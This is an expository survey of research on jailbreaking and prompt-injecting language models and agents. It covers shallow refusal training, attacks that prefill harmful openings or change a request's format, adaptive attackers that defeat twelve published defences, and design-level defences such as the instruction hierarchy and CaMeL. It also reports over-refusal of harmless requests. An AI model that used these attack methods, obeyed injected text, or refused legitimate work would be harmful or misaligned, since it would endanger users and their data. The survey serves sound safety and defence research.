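*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found a more specific weakness. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. The paper compared how safety-trained models and their pretrained versions predicted each token of harmful answers. The predictions differed a lot over the first few tokens and much less after that.

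Whether a model refuses depends largely on those first tokens. Llama 2, Meta's open model, began its responses to 96% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 69% of the time. Forcing it to start with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced that to 2%.

A little arithmetic shows how training could settle for so little. Write x for the request, h₁ for the first token of a harmful answer and h₂… for the rest:

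P(harmful answer | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂… | x, h₁)

Suppose the two factors start at 0.5 and 0.9, giving 0.45. If training cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second alone, the product falls to 0.0009 and the model looks safe. But an attacker who can supply the first token still has a 0.9 chance of getting a harmful answer. Ordinary training does little to prevent this, because people who write sample refusals don't begin them with part of a harmful answer, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening for training to penalise. The unchanged second factor also helps explain why getting a model to start with an eager phrase works so well as an attack.

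As a remedy, the team trained Llama 2 on 256 examples that included harmful answers breaking off into a refusal. The refusal came immediately half the time, and after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer otherwise. The team also mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful.

After the training, attacks that supply the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer succeeded 4.5% of the time, down from 57%. The training also helped against attacks that it did not imitate. The success rate of an attack that adds an optimised string fell from 66% to 19% on one set of requests and from 37% to 18% on another. Changing the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words worked 11% of the time, down from 55%. The model's win rate against a reference model on everyday tasks fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

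That is a good result for 256 examples, but *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the protection from this kind of training weakens as the harmful opening gets longer. Its alternative inserts the marker that normally begins the assistant's turn and reads the network's internal state at that point. This kept the refusal rate near 100% even after 2,500 tokens of harmful text. Outsiders cannot read Claude Sonnet 4's internal state, but inserting an extra turn alone brought its refusal rate back to at least 90%. The networks evidently still detect that the text is harmful long after ordinary refusal training has stopped affecting what they write.

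*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, and its method relies on that shallowness. It trains a model to begin with a short assessment of the request and a decision on whether to answer, so that the decision is made in the early tokens, where training has the most effect.

### The same request in different forms

Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, tested whether refusals depend on what a request means rather than how it is presented. They wrote harmful requests and presented each in several forms: in one message or spread over several, as text or as pictures of text, and in English, Welsh or Tamil. A model passes if, whenever it responds safely to one form of a request, it also responds safely to the others.

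Averaged over the models, requests in a single message succeeded 21% of the time and requests spread over several messages 24%. The averages hide how often the form decided the outcome. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 42% worked only when spread over several messages and 8% only in a single one. The results for English text and plain pictures of it varied even more:

| Model | Text | One image | Several images |
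|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 72% | 30% |

An attack counted as successful if the model engaged with the harmful request at all in any of three attempts, which is a low bar. This is also not strictly a held-out test, because only the developers know which forms their safety training included. Still, no single form was hard for every model. Gemini 1.5 Flash was weakest on single images, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet was strongest, and both Gemini models refused every harmful text request in Welsh and Tamil. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused 69% of harmless requests in these unusual formats, so the format itself caused some of its refusals.

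The team then built a guardrail that has GPT-4o rewrite each input as a plain English instruction and returns a refusal if GPT-4o would refuse that instruction. The guardrail cut the success rate of the two strongest image attacks from 44% to 6%, but wrongful refusals rose from 13% to 17%. GPT-4o could already refuse most of these requests, but only when they came in a familiar form. Because the model wasn't retrained, the result is better evidence of where the failure lies than of what refusal training can achieve. An attacker who knew about the guardrail could try to mislead the rewriting step.

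Attackers can also combine techniques. The best combined attack that Wei and colleagues tried worked on 94% of requests to GPT-4, while none of its techniques alone worked on more than half. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reported a similar effect on gpt-oss-20b, a small model whose weights OpenAI has published. One technique succeeded in 14.3% of attempts, and a combination of three succeeded in 71.4%.

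Those percentages are less precise than they sound, because they represent one and five out of seven categories of harm, with ten prompts in each. Two of the three techniques together worked as well as all three. Shida and colleagues suggest that the combination overloads the model's reasoning, but they measured only whether the attack worked.

How a model learns to refuse seems to matter more than how many attack techniques its training covers. Twenty techniques can be combined in more than a million ways, which would be a serious problem for a defence that had to learn each combination separately, but not for one that recognises the underlying request. The defence in *AttentionSwitch* worked about equally well whichever single family of harmful examples it was trained on. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, a model trained on 63,000 examples to check its draft answers did better against every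 attack than a model trained in the ordinary way on 262,000.

### What a small open model can show

Researchers like models such as gpt-oss-20b because they can run them freely and inspect their internals. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-20b resists known jailbreaks about as well as OpenAI's larger o4-mini, but is generally worse at putting a developer's instructions above a user's. Shida and colleagues' attack targeted that ordering of instructions, so their success rate probably overstates how well the attack would work on o4-mini, let alone on the strongest systems of 2026.

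Tests on a small model can show that a kind of failure exists and how it happens, but not how often it happens in a leading system, which has had more safety training and usually has separate classifiers around it. The failure rate in the small model can be higher or lower than in the leading system. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted Base64 requests only because it could not read them, so a test on that model alone would have missed the problem in GPT-4.

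### Refusal-escape directions

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) traces jailbreaks to the internal workings of the network, which turns a prompt into a long list of numbers. Some small changes to those numbers alter the network's representation of how harmful the prompt is, and others do not. If refusal depended only on harmful meaning, changes that leave that meaning intact would not affect it. A refusal-escape direction is a change that preserves the harmful meaning but moves the network from refusing towards answering.

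In an invented example, a network has two inputs, h for harmful meaning and n for everything else. Its refusal score is 3h + 0.5n, and it refuses when the score is above 2. A prompt with h = 1 and n = 0 scores 3, so the network refuses. If an attacker lowers n to −3, the score drops to 1.5 and the network answers, although h has not changed. In a real network, one finds directions that affect refusal but not harmful meaning by calculating how each input number affects the choice between answering and refusing, then subtracting the part that works through harmful meaning.

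To remove these escape directions completely, the network's main layers would have to cancel effects that arise elsewhere, for instance in the steps that rescale its signals. The same layers also produce its answers to harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues assume that the functions involved are analytic, which means that their values on any small region determine their values everywhere connected to it. For example, two polynomials that agree on a short interval agree everywhere. So if the layers cancel the escape directions perfectly for harmful prompts, this also determines how they behave on harmless ones. If good answers to harmless prompts require different behaviour, no choice of weights can do both.

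This trade-off between safety and usefulness is real, but it applies only to perfect cancellation. A network might shrink its escape directions until they hardly matter, just as two different polynomials can nearly match on one interval and be far apart on another. A direction in the space of numbers also need not correspond to any text a user could type.

The experiments tested five kinds of jailbreak on five open models with 4 to 14 billion weights. Nearly all of the measured shift from refusing to answering ran along the escape directions. Some of this agreement with the theory may come from the set-up, because a single direction represented each prompt's harmful meaning, and in a space with many thousands of dimensions almost any other direction is nearly at right angles to it. The theory gives a plausible account of what a jailbreak does inside a network, but it does not predict how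 hard the next one will be to find.

### Do jailbreaks reveal misaligned goals?

Some people conclude from this evidence that if training cannot instil a simple goal in current models, we should not expect it to instil harder ones in much more capable systems. "Do not help people cause serious harm" is about as simple as a moral rule can be. It appears throughout the text that models learn from, and developers have spent years training models to follow it. Models can usually tell that a jailbroken request is harmful, yet they comply. On this view, they have learned a goal that matches the rule on the training examples but differs from it elsewhere, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

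One reply is that a model can be fooled without having bad aims. Some jailbreaks invent circumstances in which helping would be right, and a model that accepts the story has made a factual mistake. This seems correct for those cases, but it does not cover a request encoded in Base64 or rephrased in the past tense, which gives the model no new reason to help. Another reply is that a language model can play many characters, and a jailbreak replaces the well-behaved assistant with a different one. That may be true, but the developer is responsible for what the model does in any character.

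Refusal failures look more like gaps in training coverage than the result of a hidden goal. If a model had a settled aim at odds with its developer's, its failures should serve that aim. In the study by Broomfield and colleagues, the failures depended on whether the words came in one picture or several, and the pattern differed between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused harmless requests in odd formats. Training on a few hundred examples removed the past-tense failure across subjects, which would be surprising if a hidden goal had caused it. The effects of training can also extend well beyond its examples. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding traits such as honesty improved results on 44 of 53 other tests.

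Part of the disagreement is over the word "goal". If a model's goal is whatever rule best describes its behaviour, then a model that refuses inconsistently has a misaligned goal by definition, and jailbreaks count against the hope that models pick up good values without much effort. But jailbreaks are weak evidence if a goal is something a model pursues across situations, because the attacker supplies the harmful aim and the model only goes along with it. Models that work against their users or developers when nobody is attacking them would be better evidence.

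## Twelve published defences retested by adaptive attackers

Several of the encouraging results for chat models come from attacks chosen in advance, such as the 35 known jailbreaks that OpenAI ran against its o-series models. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues, a group with members at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested how reliable such results are by attacking twelve published defences with methods adapted to each. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Against most of the twelve, the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

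### The defences

Three of the twelve defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting puts markers around trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material, so that the model is less likely to lose track of it. RPO uses an optimiser to find added text that makes the model refuse a collection of earlier attacks.

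Another three defences retrain the model itself. Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign target prompt injections. Their developers produced attack examples with a mixture of hand-written rules and optimisation, then trained the model to resist them.

Four of the twelve defences are filters, which flag suspicious text before or after the main model handles it: PromptGuard, PIGuard, Google's Model Armor and a detector from the company Protect AI. Model Armor's design is proprietary. The other three are small language models trained on a mix of harmless prompts and known attacks.

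The last two defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspect text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text probably contains other instructions that it followed. MELON runs an AI agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary the second time. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction for that action probably came from something it read rather than from the user.

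### The attackers

In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposes some text, scores how well it worked, keeps the promising attempts and revises them. The team ran this loop in four ways.

Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal numbers to choose which tokens to change. The method works well on images, but small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects, so the team considers it unreliable for text and used it only on RPO.

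In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model without safety training writes an attack, sees the defended system's response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds per session. The team ran 32 sessions for each case and used the scores to update the attacking model's weights. Against Data Sentinel, this attacker failed almost completely at first. Partway through training, it found a few partly successful attacks and quickly refined them into one that exploited details of the defence.

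The search attack keeps a pool of candidate texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites some of them, a second model rates the results from 1 to 10, and the best go back into the pool. This repeats for up to 800 queries to the target. Against filters, the attacker also saw the filter's confidence.

Finally, the team held a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In each of the 40 challenges, contestants wrote text meant to make an agent do something its user had not requested. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but did not know whether it had a defence. Shorter attacks earned more points, so contestants had a reason to keep experimenting after they had succeeded.

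Automated attackers sometimes learn to fool the scoring instead of the defence. The team therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

### Fixed attacks against adaptive ones

For eight of the defences, the team used AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks for AI agents that comes with fixed attacks. The table compares one of these attacks with the adaptive search. The median leaves out cases where the search never succeeded.

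| Model and defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| with Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| with Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| with Protect AI's detector | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| with PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
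| with Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| with MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 35% | 100% | 14 | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B retrained as MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2%. In other tests, reinforcement learning attacks succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel, and 98% of the time against RPO. Keeping a defence secret would not have helped much. The search attack beat MELON on Llama 3.3 in 76% of cases without information about how MELON worked, and in 95% with it.

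The results for GPT-5 Mini show most clearly how fixed attacks can mislead. The fixed attack never worked on this model, even with no defence, while the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time. A developer could have added a useless defence, tested it with the fixed attack and reported a perfect score. Spotlighting and PIGuard cut the adaptive search's success rate to 47% and 49%, although the team expects that a larger search budget would raise these figures.

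As a group, people did better than the automated search. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one contestant succeeded in every one. But this compares a single run of the search with up to several hundred people. Only three contestants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The contest is therefore good evidence that a large group of people can get past these defences, but it doesn't show that a typical skilled person is much better than the search.

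### What the failures say about training

At least seven of the twelve defences depend on training: the three retrained models, three of the filters and Data Sentinel's detector. All seven failed, which might seem like strong support for a structural limit.

But most of these defences learned from attacks that their developers had prepared in advance. Researchers had already seen this kind of training fail on images, where only attacks optimised inside the training loop produced lasting gains. The retest shows that language-model developers repeated a known mistake. Data Sentinel does not fit this explanation neatly, because its developers trained the detector with a minimax objective, the general form that Mądry and colleagues used for images. It may have failed because the attacks inside its training loop covered too narrow a range, but the retest did not investigate that.

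The team left out systems in which an agent commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted material, because the team's attack was certain to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. The twelve are a fair sample of popular defences, but not of everything developers can do.

MetaSecAlign shows most clearly what training on prepared attacks achieved, because the retest covered both it and Llama 3.3 70B, the model its developers started from. The training cut the fixed attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but the adaptive search's only from 100% to 96%. The adaptive attacker did need about two and a half times as many queries after the training, but 37 queries is still very few.

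In a more recent defence, *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, alongside an attacker that can plant several injections during one task, revising each after seeing how the agent responded to the last. Each also trained against older versions of the other, so the defender kept practising against earlier attacks. The researchers then ran these attackers against two stronger models, kept the runs in which those models finished the task safely, and trained the defender to imitate those runs.

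| Training | Adaptive attack success | Tasks completed safely under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Against fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Against a learning attacker | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| Against a learning attacker, then imitation | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Putting the attacker in the training loop helped only modestly by itself. Most of the improvement came from showing the defender examples of safe, successful runs, although collecting them required the trained attackers. The attacker used to measure these figures revised its injections during a task but was not retrained for each defence. KataGo's defences also looked strong until Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker against each finished version. The 0.2% is promising, but it would be stronger evidence if it came from an attacker trained specifically to beat the final model.

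Some developers have begun to test their defences against adaptive attackers. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a separate attacker for each target model, including the defended ones.

### The objection about unlimited budgets

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large amount of computing power, and say they were not trying to measure how hard any defence is to break. One could therefore object that their results show little about practical security. Someone with enough time and money can defeat nearly any real security measure, and a defence is often worth having if it makes an attack too expensive for most people.

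They reply that security may rest on computational difficulty, as in cryptography, but only if the computation needed is beyond current technology. A defence that fails after a day on a GPU cluster does not qualify. This is a good reason not to call such a defence robust, but a developer might still want to use it to slow attackers down.

The objection is weak for these twelve defences, however, because the successful searches were short. On AgentDojo, the median number of queries needed for a first success ranged from 13 to 110 across the models and defences tested. A better criticism is that the attackers could query the defended system repeatedly without being blocked, and could see a filter's confidence score, which real attackers often cannot.

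Counting queries also misses differences in how much computing power attacks need. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared attacks on ten models by this measure. Within a single model, the computing power needed for a successful attack varied by up to about five times between categories of harm. Larger models were better at resisting attacks that use gradients, but not much better at resisting attacks that fill in a template, which need little computing power. An attacker can also reduce the computation needed by developing a gradient-based attack on one model and using it on another. Making the most computationally demanding attack harder may therefore have no effect on an attacker who would use the least demanding one.

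### Computing power on each side

A better measurement would show how the computing power an attacker needs changes as the defender uses more. Suppose a developer trains a defence with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power, and a new attacker learns to beat each version. If the attacker needs 5 units every time, the method has hit a structural limit, because extra training doesn't make the defence harder to beat. If the attacker needs 5, then 15, then 45 units, the defender's computing power has to grow faster than the attacker's, but there is no structural limit. If the attacker needs 5, then 100, then 2,000 units, the defender only has to keep adding computing power, and any present weakness is a matter of lag.

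Howe and colleagues found slopes below 1 at every model size. This fits the middle pattern, not the flat line that a structural limit would produce. The lines are even flatter when the attack differs from the one used in training.

The defender trains a model once, while these charts show the computing power an attacker uses on a single message. On the spam task, an attack using a millionth of the computing power that went into pretraining the model succeeded about half the time before adversarial training. Adversarial training that used ten times as much computing power as this one attack cut the rate to under 10%. This strongly favours a developer whose model receives millions of messages. The advantage is smaller if attackers can find a universal jailbreak, because they can reuse it many times.

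Howe and colleagues also measured how quickly success rises as an attacker spends more. If ρ is the success rate and κ the attacker's computing power, their results roughly follow

ρ / (1 − ρ) = c κ^a

where c and a are constants for each model and task. The left side is the odds of success. Going from a 2% success rate to 50% means raising the odds from 1/49 to 1, a factor of 49. If a is 1, the attacker needs 49 times as much computing power, but if a is one half, the attacker needs 49², or about 2,400 times as much. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk about this research, Adam Gleave points out that larger models tended to do better on both counts: attacks started from a lower success rate and improved more slowly. There were exceptions, including one attack that improved faster on larger models in the spam task.

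The choice of training attack mattered as much here as it did in the retest. Models trained against a strong, gradient-based attack also resisted a weaker one that builds its text token by token, and this protection was still growing when the experiments ended. Training on random strings of tokens gave larger models much less protection against the gradient-based attack. The researchers note that finding training attacks more efficiently could change the slopes in the defender's favour.

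It is risky to extend such curves far beyond the data. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) studied an attack that tries many random variations of a request until one works, and found that success follows a simple law:

−log(success rate) = a N^(−b)

Here N is the number of attempts and the exponent b measures how fast the attack improves. The researchers used this formula to predict results using a tenth of the attempts. But *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. Doubling the attempts reduces the left side of the formula by about 7% when the exponent is 0.1 and by 75% when it is 2. A forecast based on the first few attempts would therefore make the model look much safer than it is. Beyond about 1,000 attempts the curve changed again, apparently because the test set had a limited number of harmful requests and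 the attack was running out of hard ones.

The attacker's ability matters as well as the budget. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models try to jailbreak one another in more than 600 pairings. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. This might favour the developers of leading models, since their attackers will mostly have weaker models. But expert human testers at the UK AI Security Institute have found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to their attacks.

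### Longer reasoning as a defence

A developer can also use more computing power when the model answers, by letting it reason for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, the source of the jailbreak scores described earlier, OpenAI also tested o1-preview and o1-mini against adaptive attackers, without adversarially training the models for these tasks.

Many of the tests had an unambiguous rule. For example, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore everything in a marked passage, which the attacker wrote to try to make the model answer 42. The attacker succeeded more often with more effort, but for any given amount of effort, the success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the attacker planted instructions on a web page.

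OpenAI also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. Each average comes from only 20 successful attacks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but going from the lowest level to the highest apparently about doubled the number of attempts needed.

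The exceptions matter because they include ordinary harmful requests. When an attacking program could rephrase a request freely, it usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. OpenAI attributes this more to the test than to the model, because once the attacker removes the signs of bad intent, an answer may be general information that the company's rules allow, even if the automatic judge counts it as harmful. That is plausible for many cases, but it also means that longer reasoning cannot help where the rules are unclear about what to refuse.

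Another attack used a prompt that persuaded the model to think less, which worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. At most settings, attacks also succeeded more often on unusually long runs, in which the model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops. Attacks succeeded almost every time when the researchers could insert numbers of any size into the model's internal representation of the prompt, though ordinary users don't have that access.

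Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on 12 open models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, varying the limit on how many tokens each could use for reasoning. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions when limited to 100 tokens and about 75% when limited to 16,000. The prompts explicitly told the models to ignore such instructions, and longer reasoning seems to have helped them do so. It made little difference to how often the models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for instance, refused about 70% of them at every limit.

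They also found that the benefit reversed when they judged only the reasoning and ignored the final answer. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to write something it should not. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing a secret, the chance of a leak is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. A leak matters if an attacker can read the reasoning, but not every lapse is harmful, because a model that repeats an injected instruction while deciding to ignore it has still done what its user wanted.

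Later tests have been less favourable to longer reasoning. In *Strong but Brittle* (2025), two jailbreaks succeeded more than 85% of the time on OpenAI's gpt-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found no reliable benefit from higher effort on GPT-5-mini. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026), switching on reasoning made Qwen-Flash easier to hijack in nearly every setting. On simulated banking tasks, one attack's success rate rose from 33% to 66%. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) describes injections written to resemble the target model's own reasoning, which succeeded up to 50% of the time on some goals where an ordinary injection always failed. All of these attacks except those on Qwen-Flash were designed for reasoning models, while most of the attacks in OpenAI's tests were not.

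McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that reasoning helps a model apply a rule only if its training has prepared it to understand the attacked input, which would explain part of this mixed record. OpenAI had found that a version of o1 that reads images mislabelled 46% of a set of altered pictures, and still mislabelled 39% when it reasoned for as long as the tests allowed, so there appears to be a ceiling on how much longer reasoning can help.

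McDonald and colleagues tested this idea on three similar image-reading models with little, moderate and extensive adversarial training. They told each model to ignore text in a picture, then altered the picture to make the model repeat that text, and scored how far the attack was from succeeding. The instruction did not help the model with the least adversarial training, barely helped the middle one, and raised the score of the one with the most from 12.4 to 21.1. They also took a reasoning model that had gained little from longer thinking and gave it a more robust image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers. The same extra reasoning then made the model significantly more robust.

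## Prompt injection in AI agents

When someone asks an AI agent to summarise their unread email, the request and the emails reach the model as one sequence of tokens. The model has to work out that the request is an instruction and the emails are only material to summarise. A prompt injection tricks the model into treating text in an email as an instruction. Nasr and colleagues retested several trained defences against this, and adaptive attackers defeated all of them. Some security experts think further training cannot fix the problem because of how language models take in text.

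### One stream for instructions and data

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a clear version of this argument in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, one of its technical directors. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly built website pastes visitors' text straight into a command, so a visitor can get the database to run a command of their own. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the database a fixed command with blanks in it and supply the visitor's text separately. The database then treats the text only as a value, whatever it contains.

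Language models have no equivalent of those blanks. Developers mark where the user's message ends and a tool's output begins, but the markers are tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and the model uses the whole sequence to predict the next token. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, and calls language models "inherently confusable". The practical advice is to limit what a model can do if an injection succeeds. For example, a model reading a stranger's email should have only the privileges the developer would give the stranger. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to do the job without a language model.

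Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) similarly described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". But OpenAI has much more confidence in training. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack this agent. The attacking model can test a draft attack in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and revise the draft before finalising it. In one case it planted an email that led the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that work and repeats the process.

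This kind of training produced lasting gains on images, but OpenAI did not publish success rates from before and after its own training, so we can't tell how much it helped.

Current models read trusted instructions and untrusted text in a single stream. This is a convincing reason why they can't guarantee resistance to prompt injection, but it is much weaker evidence of how often attacks will succeed. A human assistant also reads both the boss's requests and strangers' letters, but rarely follows harmful instructions in the letters. The argument is also limited to today's models. When Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) called prevention impossible in the general case, a reader replied that this is plausible for single-stream models, but that other architectures seem possible.

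### Training models to rank instructions

The main trained defence teaches a model to give some sources more authority than others. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, then anything that arrives through a tool, such as a web page.

The team needed examples of instructions the model should follow and instructions it should ignore. For the first kind, they took a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", split it into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels of authority, and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the developer. For the second kind, they inserted a conflicting instruction at a lower level and trained the model to give the answer it would have given without that instruction. An attacking model, rewarded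 for confusing its target, wrote the instructions that the team hid in search results.

Resistance improved by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on attacks that the team had deliberately left out of training, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. The second result counts against the idea that training covers only the attacks it included. However, the trained model wrongly refused more often on two sets of harmless prompts written to resemble attacks.

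Wallace and colleagues still expected their models to be vulnerable to powerful attacks. Training changes the model's weights so that it is less likely to obey instructions marked as coming from a tool. But the attacker's wording also affects that likelihood, and nothing outside the model checks the result. Training therefore produces a strong tendency that an attacker can try to overcome.

Training a model never to act on lower-ranked text wouldn't work either, because the model would ignore a web page's "click here for the score" when the user wanted the score. The model has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's purpose, and attackers can write instructions that appear to serve it.

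How far the tendency carries over depends on the tasks. On a new set of tasks that are harder to plan in advance, *AgentDyn* (2026) found that attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded more than four times as often as on AgentDojo. The training methods can probably be improved. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that no published method had trained models on more than three or four levels of authority, or penalised serious violations more than minor ones.

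### CaMeL, a defence by design

In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL, a system designed on the assumption that a model may be fooled. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to split an agent between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise Monday's meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague, Tom.

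1. A planning model sees the request and a description of each tool, but none of the user's files. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and emails the summary to Tom.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them where the planning model cannot see them.
3. A quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools, so if the notes tell it to delete files, it can't.
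4. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before using a tool, it checks this record against security policies, such as a rule that private data may go only to people allowed to read it.

Untrusted text cannot add a step to the program, even if the notes take complete control of the quarantined model, because the planner finished the program before the notes were opened. The text can still affect which branch the program takes if the planner wrote a branch that depends on it.

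Prompt injection can also affect what the agent writes. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an agent that emails someone's schedule to their boss. A malicious calendar entry can change what the email says, but cannot make the agent do anything else. The security policies limit some of this damage, mainly by controlling where data goes.

Prompt injection is harder to prevent when the user wants the agent to obey a document. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL without its policies on a task in which the user says to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so instructions in the file could trigger any of them. The attacker could therefore use any tool without adding a step to the program. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in these reruns but completed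 far fewer tasks. The CaMeL paper excludes such requests from what the system is meant to protect against, which seems fair, since the user has asked the agent to treat the file's contents as instructions.

One way to define a defence's goal is to compare the agent with an imaginary one that runs the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) calls an agent secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it about the user's data that the imaginary agent would not also reveal. Publishing a document at the user's request is therefore not a failure, because the imaginary agent would publish it too. A computer can check a proof that a particular design meets this standard regardless of what the model inside it does.

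CaMeL's guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. A coordinating agent got job applicants' details from a database agent and passed a summary to a messaging agent. The first two agents treated an instruction hidden in the database as data, but the messaging agent received it as part of its request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Giving the agents separate channels for instructions and data prevented this. Across five models, static attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with separate channels.

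### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

CaMeL's planning model has to write its program before seeing any of the data, so it can't adjust when a file is missing or a web page has an unexpected layout. On industrial maintenance tasks divided among several agents, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points, averaged over five models. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points. The separate channels lowered those two models' completion rate by less than one further point.

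Other teams have measured heavier losses, though they were comparing CaMeL with their own systems. In tests for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that CaMeL often stopped after fetching a document, without answering the user or taking the final action. Some of its low attack success rate therefore came from leaving tasks unfinished, since an agent that stops early has fewer chances to carry out injected instructions.

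Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to defend because what they see on the screen is untrusted. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design for these agents, which then used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. Fake cookie banners and slightly altered pixels could still mislead the model that reads the screen, and extra checks did not reliably catch them.

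These losses explain why developers keep working on trained defences. The losses that come with a guarantee may keep shrinking as planners get stronger, but some tasks will always require an agent to read something before it can decide what to do.

### Attack rates in July 2026

The most detailed recent figures are in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the company's tests of the model. They come from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several developers.

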